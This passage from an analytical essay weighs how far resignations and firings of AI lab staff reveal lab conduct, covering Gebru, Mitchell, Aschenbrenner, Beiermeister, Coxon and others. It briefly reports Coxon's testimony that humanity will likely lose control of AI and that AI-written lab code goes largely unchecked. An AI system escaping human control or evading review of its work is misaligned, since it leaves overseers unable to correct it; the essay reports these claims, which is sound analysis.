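Turner's account helps show how Google treats people who object. He criticised the deal in a large internal channel, organised a petition and wrote to executives above his own managers. When Google signed, he called the deal "Shameful" on X while still an employee. He describes no punishment for any of this, and he chose when to leave. The company seems to have tolerated his objections and mostly ignored them. A firing could not have shown this, because Google might simply have run out of patience. But Turner's experience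 may not be typical. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over an earlier military project in 2018, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and made it harder for staff to organise.

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that another DeepMind employee, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation shows that someone else at DeepMind shared Turner's objection, but she adds little evidence about the contract itself. Her main claim is that the technology will do more harm than good in present-day society, a judgement that no document could prove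 or disprove.

### The Anthropic researcher who testified in New York

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the month before he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He came voluntarily at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena.

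Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI if development continued as it was, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Anthropic could answer this with records of how many changes a person had reviewed and how many faults had been missed. Coxon's evidence is probably more reliable about Anthropic than about OpenAI, since he had just left Anthropic.

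The companies' replies at the hearing were about risk in general. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Menin asked the companies to put a number on the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company welcomed "smart regulation". Neither reply helps an outsider decide whether engineers at the two companies still read the code that AI writes.

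Coxon's resignation letter was viewed more than 100 million times within days and brought three senators with very different views on AI together behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Within days of his resignation, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said AI development needed to slow down. Their agreement makes Coxon's fear hard to dismiss as eccentric. But it is not evidence that Anthropic was careless, since a lab's chief executive can want the whole industry to slow down and still believe their own company is careful.

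### What resignations leave out

Resignation letters are often kinder than the writer's real opinion. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI. In October 2025 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He may have meant both statements, but anyone who relied on the farewell message would not have known about the accusation, which was more important.

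Miles Brundage wrote a more useful friendly letter when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2024. He had advised the company's leaders on how ready OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also wanted more freedom to publish than the company allowed, but he still described OpenAI as a good place for many people to work.

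OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision to leave, and it did not contest his assessment. His criticisms are easier to believe than those of someone with nothing good to say about the company, because he also praised it where he thought it deserved praise. But he gave few details about which papers OpenAI had held back or why, so outsiders could not judge whether its limits on publishing were reasonable. In March 2025, after he had left, he publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, an early model that it had released in stages in 2019. Anyone could check that accusation against what the company had published at the time.

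People who move to a competitor have a reason to criticise the lab they left. Leike's move to Anthropic would seriously weaken his claim about the computing shortage if other people had not confirmed it. People who leave the industry can also have a motive. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, and his work there would attract less interest if people thought the danger was small.

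Contracts can stop some people who resign from speaking at all, and stop others from giving the details outsiders would need to check their complaints. The share of OpenAI's computing power that went to Leike's team was probably confidential, which may be why he wrote only that the team had struggled. Turner left out material that supported his case to respect private conversations.

Some people resign because they expect to be fired. Nothing public suggests that any of the researchers discussed here did this, but outsiders would not necessarily know. Some evidence suggests that Brundage did not. By his account, OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company with funding and early access to its models, which a lab would be unlikely to do for a critic it was pushing out. However, OpenAI also disbanded his AGI Readiness team as he left, which might suggest that it wanted him gone.

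### Have resigners disclosed more than fired staff?

The claims that held up best were about something an outsider could look for, such as a test in India, a published promise or the wording of a contract, and someone besides the resigner had the evidence. Microsoft had records of its tests, Leike's colleagues knew which requests OpenAI had refused, and reporters obtained the terms of the Pentagon agreement. Predictions of catastrophe may turn out to be the resigners' most important claims, but resigning does little to show that they are correct.

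In these cases, resigners have told the public more than fired researchers about how labs make decisions and spend money, partly for practical reasons. Turner had months to decide what he could properly reveal, and he could keep working while he prepared to leave. A fired researcher usually loses access to the company's systems at once and has to begin by answering an accusation. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 therefore had to devote much of their public statements to why they had lost their jobs. Those statements gave outsiders some information about how OpenAI investigates its staff, a process a resigner may never go through.

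The comparison rests on a few well-known people and leaves out those who resigned without saying anything. A firing can also lead other people to demand information that the fired researcher cannot give. After the October firings, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

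## What if the two sides disagree about whether it was a firing?

Comparing resignations with firings is harder when the two sides disagree about which one happened. Timnit Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, and was still saying so six months later.

### Timnit Gebru's last weeks at Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of AI. In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of writing to produce text. Mitchell and other members of the team joined them. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), their draft, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that training these models used a lot of energy, that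 nobody could check such large collections of text for racist and sexist language, and that the models' fluent text could easily fool people. Google already used one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

The paper reviewed earlier research and contained no new experiments. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that one academic who saw it thought it was "middle of the road". Gebru submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later, Vice reported. But on 19 November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the 27th. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, which he could read to Gebru but not send to her. Gebru wrote a six-page response. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia replied only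 by asking her to confirm she had followed the instruction.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process. If Google refused, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team. The second email went to an internal list for women and allies at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for acting on them.

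Gebru learned the next evening that her job was over, when a member of her team messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. It said that Google would not meet her conditions and was "accepting her resignation", as Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) puts it. Kacholia added that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of Gebru's email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru answered on Twitter that she had not resigned. She had "asked for simple conditions first" and had said that she would respond after her vacation, according to Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*.

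Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff on 3 December, which he later put online. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, rather than the two weeks Google required, and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said Gebru had threatened to leave if Google did not meet her demands, and added, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

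More than 200 Google employees had signed an open letter of protest by that evening, according to NPR (2020). By 15 December, over 2,600 employees had signed, along with 4,300 people outside the company. The signatories called her exit "unprecedented research censorship" and an act of retaliation. Employees took some risk by signing, so the letter is good evidence that many of them distrusted Google's account. But few of them could have seen the emails between Gebru and Kacholia, so it is weak evidence of what those emails contained.

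Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Gebru's departure neither a firing nor a resignation. In a memo on 9 December, he apologised for the doubts it had caused, promised a review and wrote that she had "left Google unhappily", according to ClickOnDetroit's *Google CEO says company will review AI scholar's abrupt exit* (2020). Gebru replied that the memo contained "no plans for accountability". A week later, her former team asked Google to offer her a more senior job than the one she had lost, and asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her, Fortune (2020) reported.

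### Did she resign?

The two sides agree about the order of events and most of the wording. Neither side seems to have published the most important email, in which Gebru set her conditions, but Dean's summary of it is close to Gebru's. Both say that she asked who had reviewed the paper and offered to agree on a date for leaving if Google refused to tell her. Mitchell, who had received a copy, wrote in a tweet reproduced by TNW that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation". This is consistent with an email that discussed leaving without using that word.

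The two sides may disagree about whether an email was a resignation. California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, often has to decide this kind of question, and its *Voluntary Quit VQ 135* sets out the rules. In one case, an employee gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November, but her employer let her work only until 31 October and did not pay her for the remaining time. The state's appeals board ruled that the employer had discharged her. In another case, the employer sent the employee home early but paid her until the date she had chosen, and the board ruled that she had quit.

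This rule applies to someone who has announced a leaving date, and Gebru had only offered to discuss one, so Vice was too quick to argue that Google had fired her under it. It is also not public whether Google paid her for any time after 2 December. But the lack of a date weakens Google's case, since it suggests that she had not yet resigned.

Google could argue that Gebru brought about her own exit by setting conditions it was bound to refuse. California's benefit rules call this a constructive quit, which requires that the employee deliberately did something that left the employer no reasonable alternative to ending the job, and knew or should have known that the job would end. For example, the rule covered a truck driver who lost his licence for driving drunk.

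A California appeals court rejected a similar argument about an employee's demands in *Kelley v. California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board* (Rubin, 2014). Stephanie Kelley, a marketing director at a cosmetics company, was on medical leave for stress when her lawyer emailed her requests to the company's lawyer. The company considered them unreasonable and ended her employment. The court held that making the requests did not amount to quitting, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Google also could have refused Gebru's conditions and asked her whether she wanted to set a date for leaving.

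These rules decide who receives benefits, and no public ruling has applied them to Gebru. But outsiders can also use one of the department's tests, which is whether the employee could still have been at work the day after they left. Gebru could not, because Google had cut off her account. By that test Google fired her, although she might well have resigned within weeks if it had simply refused her conditions.

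### Why did Google end her employment?

Google's managers gave Gebru and the staff different explanations. Kacholia told Gebru that her employment had to end at once because of her email to the list. Dean did not give staff that reason, and mentioned the email only to say that he felt bad about it and to ask people to continue their diversity work. If Gebru had simply resigned, Google would not have needed a complaint about her conduct to explain her exit. The complaint explains why Google ended her employment at once, and it suggests that managers wanted her gone.

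A company could reasonably object when a manager tells hundreds of colleagues to stop doing work it assigned them. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and described a bitter argument on a mailing list that summer. Google said its managers had explained their objections to the paper poorly because they feared she would circulate them within the company. But even people at Google who thought she had behaved badly considered its response clumsy.

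Dean's reasons for blocking the paper are less convincing than the complaint about the list email. Gebru's supporters at Google published internal review figures showing that 41% of approvals came after the deadline and most of the others just before it. If those figures are right, Google often tolerated lateness. They do not show whether managers ordered anyone else to withdraw a late paper, which would be the better comparison. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft had 128 references, and the conference later accepted it.

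All of this suggests that Google treated the paper unusually, but it doesn't explain why. Gebru and others thought the company was suppressing criticism of a profitable technology. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival responsible-AI teams felt Gebru was intruding on their territory. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why Google ended Gebru's employment so quickly when the publicity was bound to be bad. The paper, the list email and two years of arguments about how Google treated women and Black employees could all have contributed.

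### Margaret Mitchell, whom Google openly fired

Nobody disputed that Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The company said an investigation had found that she broke its code of conduct and security policies by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" from its systems, according to Fortune (2021).

Mitchell had kept notes in her work email about incidents that she considered discriminatory. After Gebru's exit, she wrote a script to retrieve them, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. Google suspended her in January and said that she had triggered an internal security system. When Google fired her, her lawyers said in a press release that it had done so after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity at Google".

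The two statements could both be true. Mitchell may have copied files against the rules, and Google may have been glad of a reason to remove a critic. Google has never shown the public which files she took. The phrase "private data of other employees" could cover notes about discrimination, which would naturally name colleagues, as well as salary or medical records. Google probably had computer logs of what the script did, so outsiders have good reason to believe that she broke a rule, but they can't tell whether Google would have fired someone who had copied the same files for an innocent purpose and had never criticised the company.

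If the security system did flag the script, the inquiry began because of what Mitchell did with the files, which counts in Google's favour. But she was using the script to collect evidence against the company, so her complaints and the breach were closely connected.

### What Google changed afterwards

On the day Google fired Mitchell, it told staff that its review of Gebru's exit had ended. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled the situation "with more sensitivity". Google did not publish the findings. It said it would consider progress on diversity in senior executives' performance reviews, which partly answered Gebru's complaint that nobody was accountable. It also put Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had shown an interest in the paper, in charge of its responsible AI teams.

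Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's research goals. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from the company's lawyers, product teams and other experts. Clearer rules might spare researchers from being ordered to withdraw a paper weeks after its approval, but they also gave product teams more influence over research that might criticise their products. Nothing in Simonite's account suggests that authors would learn who had objected to their work, as Gebru had asked to.

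Nicholas Carlini, a researcher still employed at Google, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in another paper on language models and removed its references to Google's own technology. His complaint is useful to outsiders who want to know how Google handled inconvenient research because it does not depend on whether Gebru resigned or how she behaved. Bengio, who managed both women, left for Apple after 14 years of working on AI at Google.

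### Barret Zoph and a new employer's account

Although Barret Zoph's exit from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 was not a safety dispute, it is useful here because his new employer had its own reasons to contest the lab's account.

Mira Murati announced on Wednesday 14 January that Thinking Machines and Zoph had parted ways, but did not say who had ended his employment. OpenAI announced his hiring the same day. Murati told employees that Thinking Machines had terminated Zoph's employment for "unethical conduct", according to a report in the technology publication Core Memory, cited by Kahn and Goldman. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that "she fired him today".

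The two companies agreed that Murati had fired Zoph but disagreed about whether the reason was serious. Simo acknowledged the reports of unethical conduct and wrote, "We do not share these concerns." She did not quite deny the allegation, since OpenAI may have looked into it and found nothing, or may have known what Zoph had done and not minded. Neither company published evidence, and the phrase "unethical conduct" does not identify what he allegedly did. Zoph and both companies either declined to comment on the record to Kahn and Goldman or did not reply.

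Thinking Machines had reportedly been discussing new funding at a $50 billion valuation, and investors dislike it when founders leave. Firing Zoph for misconduct would look better to them than losing him to a competitor. OpenAI had just given Zoph a senior job, so accepting the allegation would have made it look careless. A former OpenAI researcher suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising.

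These motives make both accounts less reliable, but some of the facts are still useful. OpenAI said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks, which supports Simo's statement that Zoph was already thinking of leaving. It does not show that the allegation was false, because Zoph could have been planning to leave and also have broken a rule. OpenAI's decision to hire him is weak evidence in his favour. A company takes a risk by putting a dishonest person in charge of others, but labs competing this hard for researchers may accept that risk.

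### Why each side wants its own word

The label affects what a former employee can claim. In California, people who quit generally need a good reason to receive unemployment benefits, while people who are fired normally lose them only for misconduct. An employer that ends the job before the notice period is over can turn a resignation into a termination, as CalChamber's *Terminating Employee Who Has Given Two Weeks' Notice* (2015) warns businesses. For a well-paid researcher, the right to sue matters more than the benefits. Someone who was fired can dispute the reason right away, but someone who resigned must first prove constructive dismissal to claim for the loss of the job.

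The effect on reputations varies more. The EDD's rules note that employers often let people resign to protect their chances of finding other work. A critic may prefer to say "fired", because losing a job for speaking up can earn more respect than leaving over a refused request. The company then has a reason to say "resigned", to avoid looking as though it punishes critics. If it is losing a valued employee to a competitor, it may prefer to say it fired them. Regardless of who was right, Gebru and Google each chose the word that made the other responsible.

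Sometimes both sides are sincere. The EDD describes an employee whose company president told him, as he remembered it, that they "should part company". He cleared his desk thinking he had lost his job, while the company thought he had resigned. The appeals board ruled that he had neither quit nor been discharged, because each side had reasonably misunderstood the other. Google could hardly claim a similar misunderstanding over Gebru's exit, since it chose the date itself and gave her conduct as the reason for ending her employment so quickly.

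An outsider who adopts one side's word may reach the wrong conclusion about the lab. With the first set of invented rates used earlier, the same events would make Google look considerably worse if they were called a firing than if they were called a resignation. A better question is how often each kind of lab would respond to a researcher's conditions by ending the job the next day.

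## What is known about OpenAI's disputed firings of 2024 and January 2026?

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 and Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026. Nobody disputes the firings themselves, but it remains unclear whether the publicly reported reasons were the real ones. On Aschenbrenner, outsiders have his own long account, a short denial from the company and some later reporting. They have much less on the other two.

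### The first report

One unnamed person told The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking. The article described Aschenbrenner as a member of a safety team and an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Altman had regained his board seat in March, and the firings were among the first staff changes to become public after that.

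The timing suggests that Altman's supporters may have wanted to get rid of people they considered disloyal, apart from any concern about leaks or safety warnings. Aschenbrenner later argued that his dismissal was politically motivated. If he is right, the firing is better evidence of how OpenAI treated the losing side of a power struggle than of how it treated safety concerns, although some of the same people were involved in both.

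### What Aschenbrenner says happened

Aschenbrenner gave his account in June 2024 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a friend of his. Aschenbrenner had reasons to want attention, since he released a series of essays about the future of AI the same day and was starting an investment firm.

By his account, the trouble began in 2023, when he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed it about security.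 Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says someone there also told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

The alleged leak involved a different document. Around autumn 2023, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He sent them to three outside researchers for feedback, which he says OpenAI staff did all the time. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document also linked to internal slides, but outsiders could not open the link.

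In the spring of 2024 a lawyer questioned him. He says the lawyer asked what he thought about AGI and the government's role in it, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman. OpenAI searched his digital records, found the document and fired him. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. OpenAI accused him of holding back during the investigation because he had not at first remembered who received the document. It also objected to his telling outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

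Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that OpenAI told him the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked what that meant, Aschenbrenner said the company meant the warning he had already received over the memo. By this account, OpenAI treated the memo as a first offence and the document as a second, and employers often punish a second offence more harshly.

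That would be fair only if he had deserved the first warning. Patel suggested that OpenAI might defend the warning by saying that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, and Aschenbrenner conceded that he could have been more diplomatic. But the board's job was to oversee the company, so it is hard to see why telling its members about a security problem would count as misconduct. If Aschenbrenner has reported the company's words correctly, OpenAI had mixed motives for firing him, which companies rarely admit. The only evidence of those words so far is his recollection, and a recording or letter containing them would nearly settle the matter.

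### Which parts of his account have support?

On 4 July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. According to the report, which The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

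The report also said Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

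The Times assumed that this was the breach Aschenbrenner had alluded to in the interview, but the dates make this doubtful. He told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date when a new employee first earns equity, usually a year after joining. If OpenAI followed the usual practice, he joined around April 2023 or later. Fortune (2025) also says he spent a year at OpenAI. If so, he could hardly have written a memo several weeks before a breach in early 2023. He may have meant another incident or misremembered the order of events. A footnote to the interview transcript says only that the transcript previously linked to the wrong incident.

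Bourgeois's denial is also narrow. Aschenbrenner says the warning was for taking the memo to the board, so OpenAI could believe that his concerns had not led to his departure and still have held the warning against him. Bourgeois did not say whether the warning existed or what OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner when it fired him. In June, OpenAI had not responded to Transformer's request for comment on his account for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

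Later reporting supports his side remark that OpenAI had not kept its 20% promise on computing power. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This adds little to his credibility on other points, because newspapers had already reported a shortfall before the interview came out.

| Aschenbrenner's claim | Other evidence |
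|---|---|
| OpenAI told staff it had fired him for leaking | The Information's source gave the same reason |
| He sent board members a memo about weak security | The New York Times reported the memo, and OpenAI acknowledged that he had raised concerns |
| A major security incident prompted him to send it | The Times found a breach in 2023, but it may not be the same incident |
| OpenAI gave Superalignment far less computing power than promised | Fortune and the New Yorker reported large shortfalls, but OpenAI says the promise covered safety work across the company |
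| The warning over the memo turned a second warning into a firing | OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure, but did not address the warning |
| Human resources warned him for going to the board | His word alone |
| A lawyer asked about his loyalty and the attempt to remove Altman | His word alone |
| The document held nothing sensitive, and staff often shared such documents | His word alone, and OpenAI's accusation of leaking implies that the document was sensitive |

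At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former director Helen Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to the Daily Journal. Altman rejected that picture of himself on the stand, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. If Toner is right, it is easier to believe that managers resented an employee who went straight to the board. But Toner was one of the directors who had removed Altman, and she was describing how he dealt with the board, not how the company disciplined staff. Reports of the trial seem to contain nothing about Aschenbrenner's own firing.

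### Was the document a leak?

OpenAI's public four-year plan for its Superalignment team ran until 2027. Aschenbrenner argued that a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 therefore revealed nothing confidential. That is a reasonable defence, but a research team can set itself a deadline without the whole company expecting AGI by then. The words about not setting timelines for preparedness could also have revealed a gap in the company's plans. Outsiders would need to read the line in context to decide whether it revealed anything confidential, and neither side has published the document.

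Even if the document did contain something confidential, how OpenAI treated other people who shared drafts would be better evidence of its motive, as it would be for Ana's lab. Aschenbrenner says he has since spoken to a few dozen former colleagues, who all thought the accusation was "insane". They had presumably heard mainly his version, but some must have known what the company normally allowed. It would help if several said publicly that they had sent similar documents to outsiders and heard no complaint.

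He also says that OpenAI had promoted him only a few months earlier, which would make poor work an unlikely reason for firing him. He quotes warm praise from Sutskever in support of the promotion, but Sutskever was his ally and a leader of his team, so the praise doesn't show what Altman's other managers thought of him.

Thezvi thought it was no coincidence that OpenAI fired the employee just before his equity cliff, and suspected that the company wanted to use the equity as leverage. But the date is weak evidence of retaliation, because a manager with doubts about a new employee has a financial reason to act before the cliff, whether the doubts are about security memos, leaks or the quality of their work.

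Aschenbrenner himself described a more ordinary explanation. He had pressed OpenAI's leaders to keep their public promises and had questioned whether the company should build AI infrastructure with dictatorships. He had also refused to sign the staff letter supporting Altman because it did not call for an independent board. He told Patel that OpenAI could reasonably have said that it disagreed with him, no longer trusted him to follow the company line and wanted to part ways. He objected mainly to how it removed him. If his general opposition was the real reason, both the accusation of leaking and his emphasis on the memo are misleading.

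### Was he right about OpenAI's security?

The 2023 breach supports part of Aschenbrenner's warning. If a lone hacker could read employees' discussions of new technology, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too. But the hacker did not reach the models, so the breach is not evidence that a spy could have stolen the weights. Fortune (2024) reported the breach alongside a flaw in a ChatGPT app, which OpenAI fixed by encrypting users' conversations, but that flaw concerned customers' privacy and has little to do with the memo.

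Some other employees shared his fear after they learned of the breach, according to The Star. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, replied that the company began investing in security years before ChatGPT. By July 2024 it was restricting access to its technical work and had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. Those steps suggest that OpenAI took the danger seriously by then, but they don't show how good its security was a year earlier or whether the memo influenced them.

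### What does Izmailov's silence mean?

Izmailov has given no public account comparable to Aschenbrenner's, and OpenAI has not said publicly what it thinks he leaked. His silence is not an admission, since he may have signed an agreement, wanted to protect his job prospects, or disliked publicity. He may also not have wanted newspapers to keep linking his name to leaking, even if he thought the firing was unjust. Aschenbrenner was unusual because he had refused to sign the exit documents and had essays to promote.

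Outsiders should not assume that Aschenbrenner's account of his own case also applies to Izmailov. There is no public report that Izmailov wrote a memo, went to the board or raised any safety concern. His time on the safety team is not evidence that he did, and he was working on reasoning when OpenAI fired him. A list of people OpenAI fired after they warned about safety should therefore leave him out unless new evidence shows that he gave such a warning.

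It is unclear whether the two firings had the same cause. Izmailov could confirm or correct much of Aschenbrenner's story if both men were accused over the same document. But if OpenAI caught Izmailov passing real secrets to someone else, his case would have no bearing on Aschenbrenner's.

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy when Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, a plan that became known as "adult mode". Two months earlier, Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", according to Fortune (2025). In October he argued that giving people a lot of freedom in how they used AI was an important part of the company's mission. He also promised that OpenAI would still forbid content that harmed others and would respond appropriately to users in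 a mental-health crisis.

Beiermeister feared that the feature would harm users' well-being and endanger children, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026). OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal article that The Currency reprinted. TechSpot adds that a male colleague had accused her of discriminating against him, which she denies, and that the firing was reportedly unrelated to any issue she had raised. OpenAI credited her with "valuable contributions".

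Many headlines mentioned both Beiermeister's firing and her opposition to ChatGPT's "adult mode", and Frank Landymore called the firing "shady" in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. In the statement that newspapers quoted, Beiermeister denied the accusation but did not say why she thought OpenAI had fired her.

The order of events is also weak evidence. A head of product policy decides what the company's products should be allowed to do, and so will often oppose something that other executives want. If she opposed a launch every few months, almost any firing date would have come soon after an objection. The timing would be more suspicious if OpenAI had ignored the colleague's complaint until she began to resist adult mode, but nobody has published the dates that would show whether it did.

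### What became of adult mode?

OpenAI delayed adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and of emotional attachment to AI, Android Authority reported. By early September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

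The best evidence for Beiermeister's worry about children is the error rate of the age-checking system OpenAI planned to use to keep minors out. The system took minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the system had checked all of them, about 12 million minors could have reached Adult Mode at that rate.

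Her worry about well-being is harder to assess because OpenAI never released the feature. But the company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed it, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". These advisers were chosen for their knowledge of the subject, so their opposition is stronger evidence than complaints from investors, who may have worried mostly about the company's reputation.

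The decision to shelve adult mode is weaker evidence that she was right. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora in the same week, and it had delayed adult mode earlier that month to focus on more important work. A company that is cutting back may drop a product even if it is harmless.

None of this shows why OpenAI fired her. The executives who made the decision in January did not know that adult mode would fail in March, so its failure does not make their motive any better or worse.

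Outsiders could learn more from how OpenAI treated the other employees who objected. If they argued as hard as she did and kept their jobs, OpenAI is less likely to have retaliated against her. Investors and outside advisers are a poor comparison, because OpenAI cannot fire an investor and probably has less reason to fear an adviser than an executive who can delay a launch.

### Could outsiders ever check the two accusations?

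Outsiders could check the accusation against Aschenbrenner much more easily than the one against Beiermeister. OpenAI should still have a copy of his document and records of when he shared it and with whom. Three people outside the company read it. Its contents are also less sensitive now, since a plan from 2023 would be of little use to a competitor at the end of 2026. OpenAI could publish the document, black out anything that still needed protection, and let readers decide whether sharing it was a leak. Aschenbrenner would take a legal risk by publishing it himself, but he could ask OpenAI for permission.

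"Discrimination" is a legal conclusion, and the public does not know what Beiermeister allegedly did. She might have been accused of denying the man a promotion, giving him worse work or making remarks about him. There would probably be emails and performance reviews about a promotion decision, but the only evidence of a remark in a meeting might be two people's memories. His privacy, unlike a technical secret, does not become less important after a year or two.

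Under SB 331, Beiermeister and the colleague could probably both say more. But the colleague may not want the public to know his name, and Beiermeister would gain little by repeating an accusation that she denies. She does not appear to have sued. If she sued, a court could examine the complaint and the related messages, though the two sides might well settle before the public saw any of them.

A company looking for a pretext might prefer an accusation that nobody can check, but a genuine complaint would be just as private, so how each inquiry began may be more useful evidence. If a colleague came forward with a complaint, OpenAI did not have to look for one. Aschenbrenner says the company questioned him about his loyalty and searched his records before firing him over a six-month-old document. OpenAI has not said what prompted the inquiry.

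OpenAI could disclose, without identifying anyone, whether the colleague complained before Beiermeister began to oppose adult mode. A complaint from before October 2025 could not have been a response to her objections, although OpenAI might still have used it as an excuse to fire her. A later complaint could be genuine, but outsiders would want to know who had encouraged it and whether someone independent of her opponents had investigated it.

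## Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers in October 2026?

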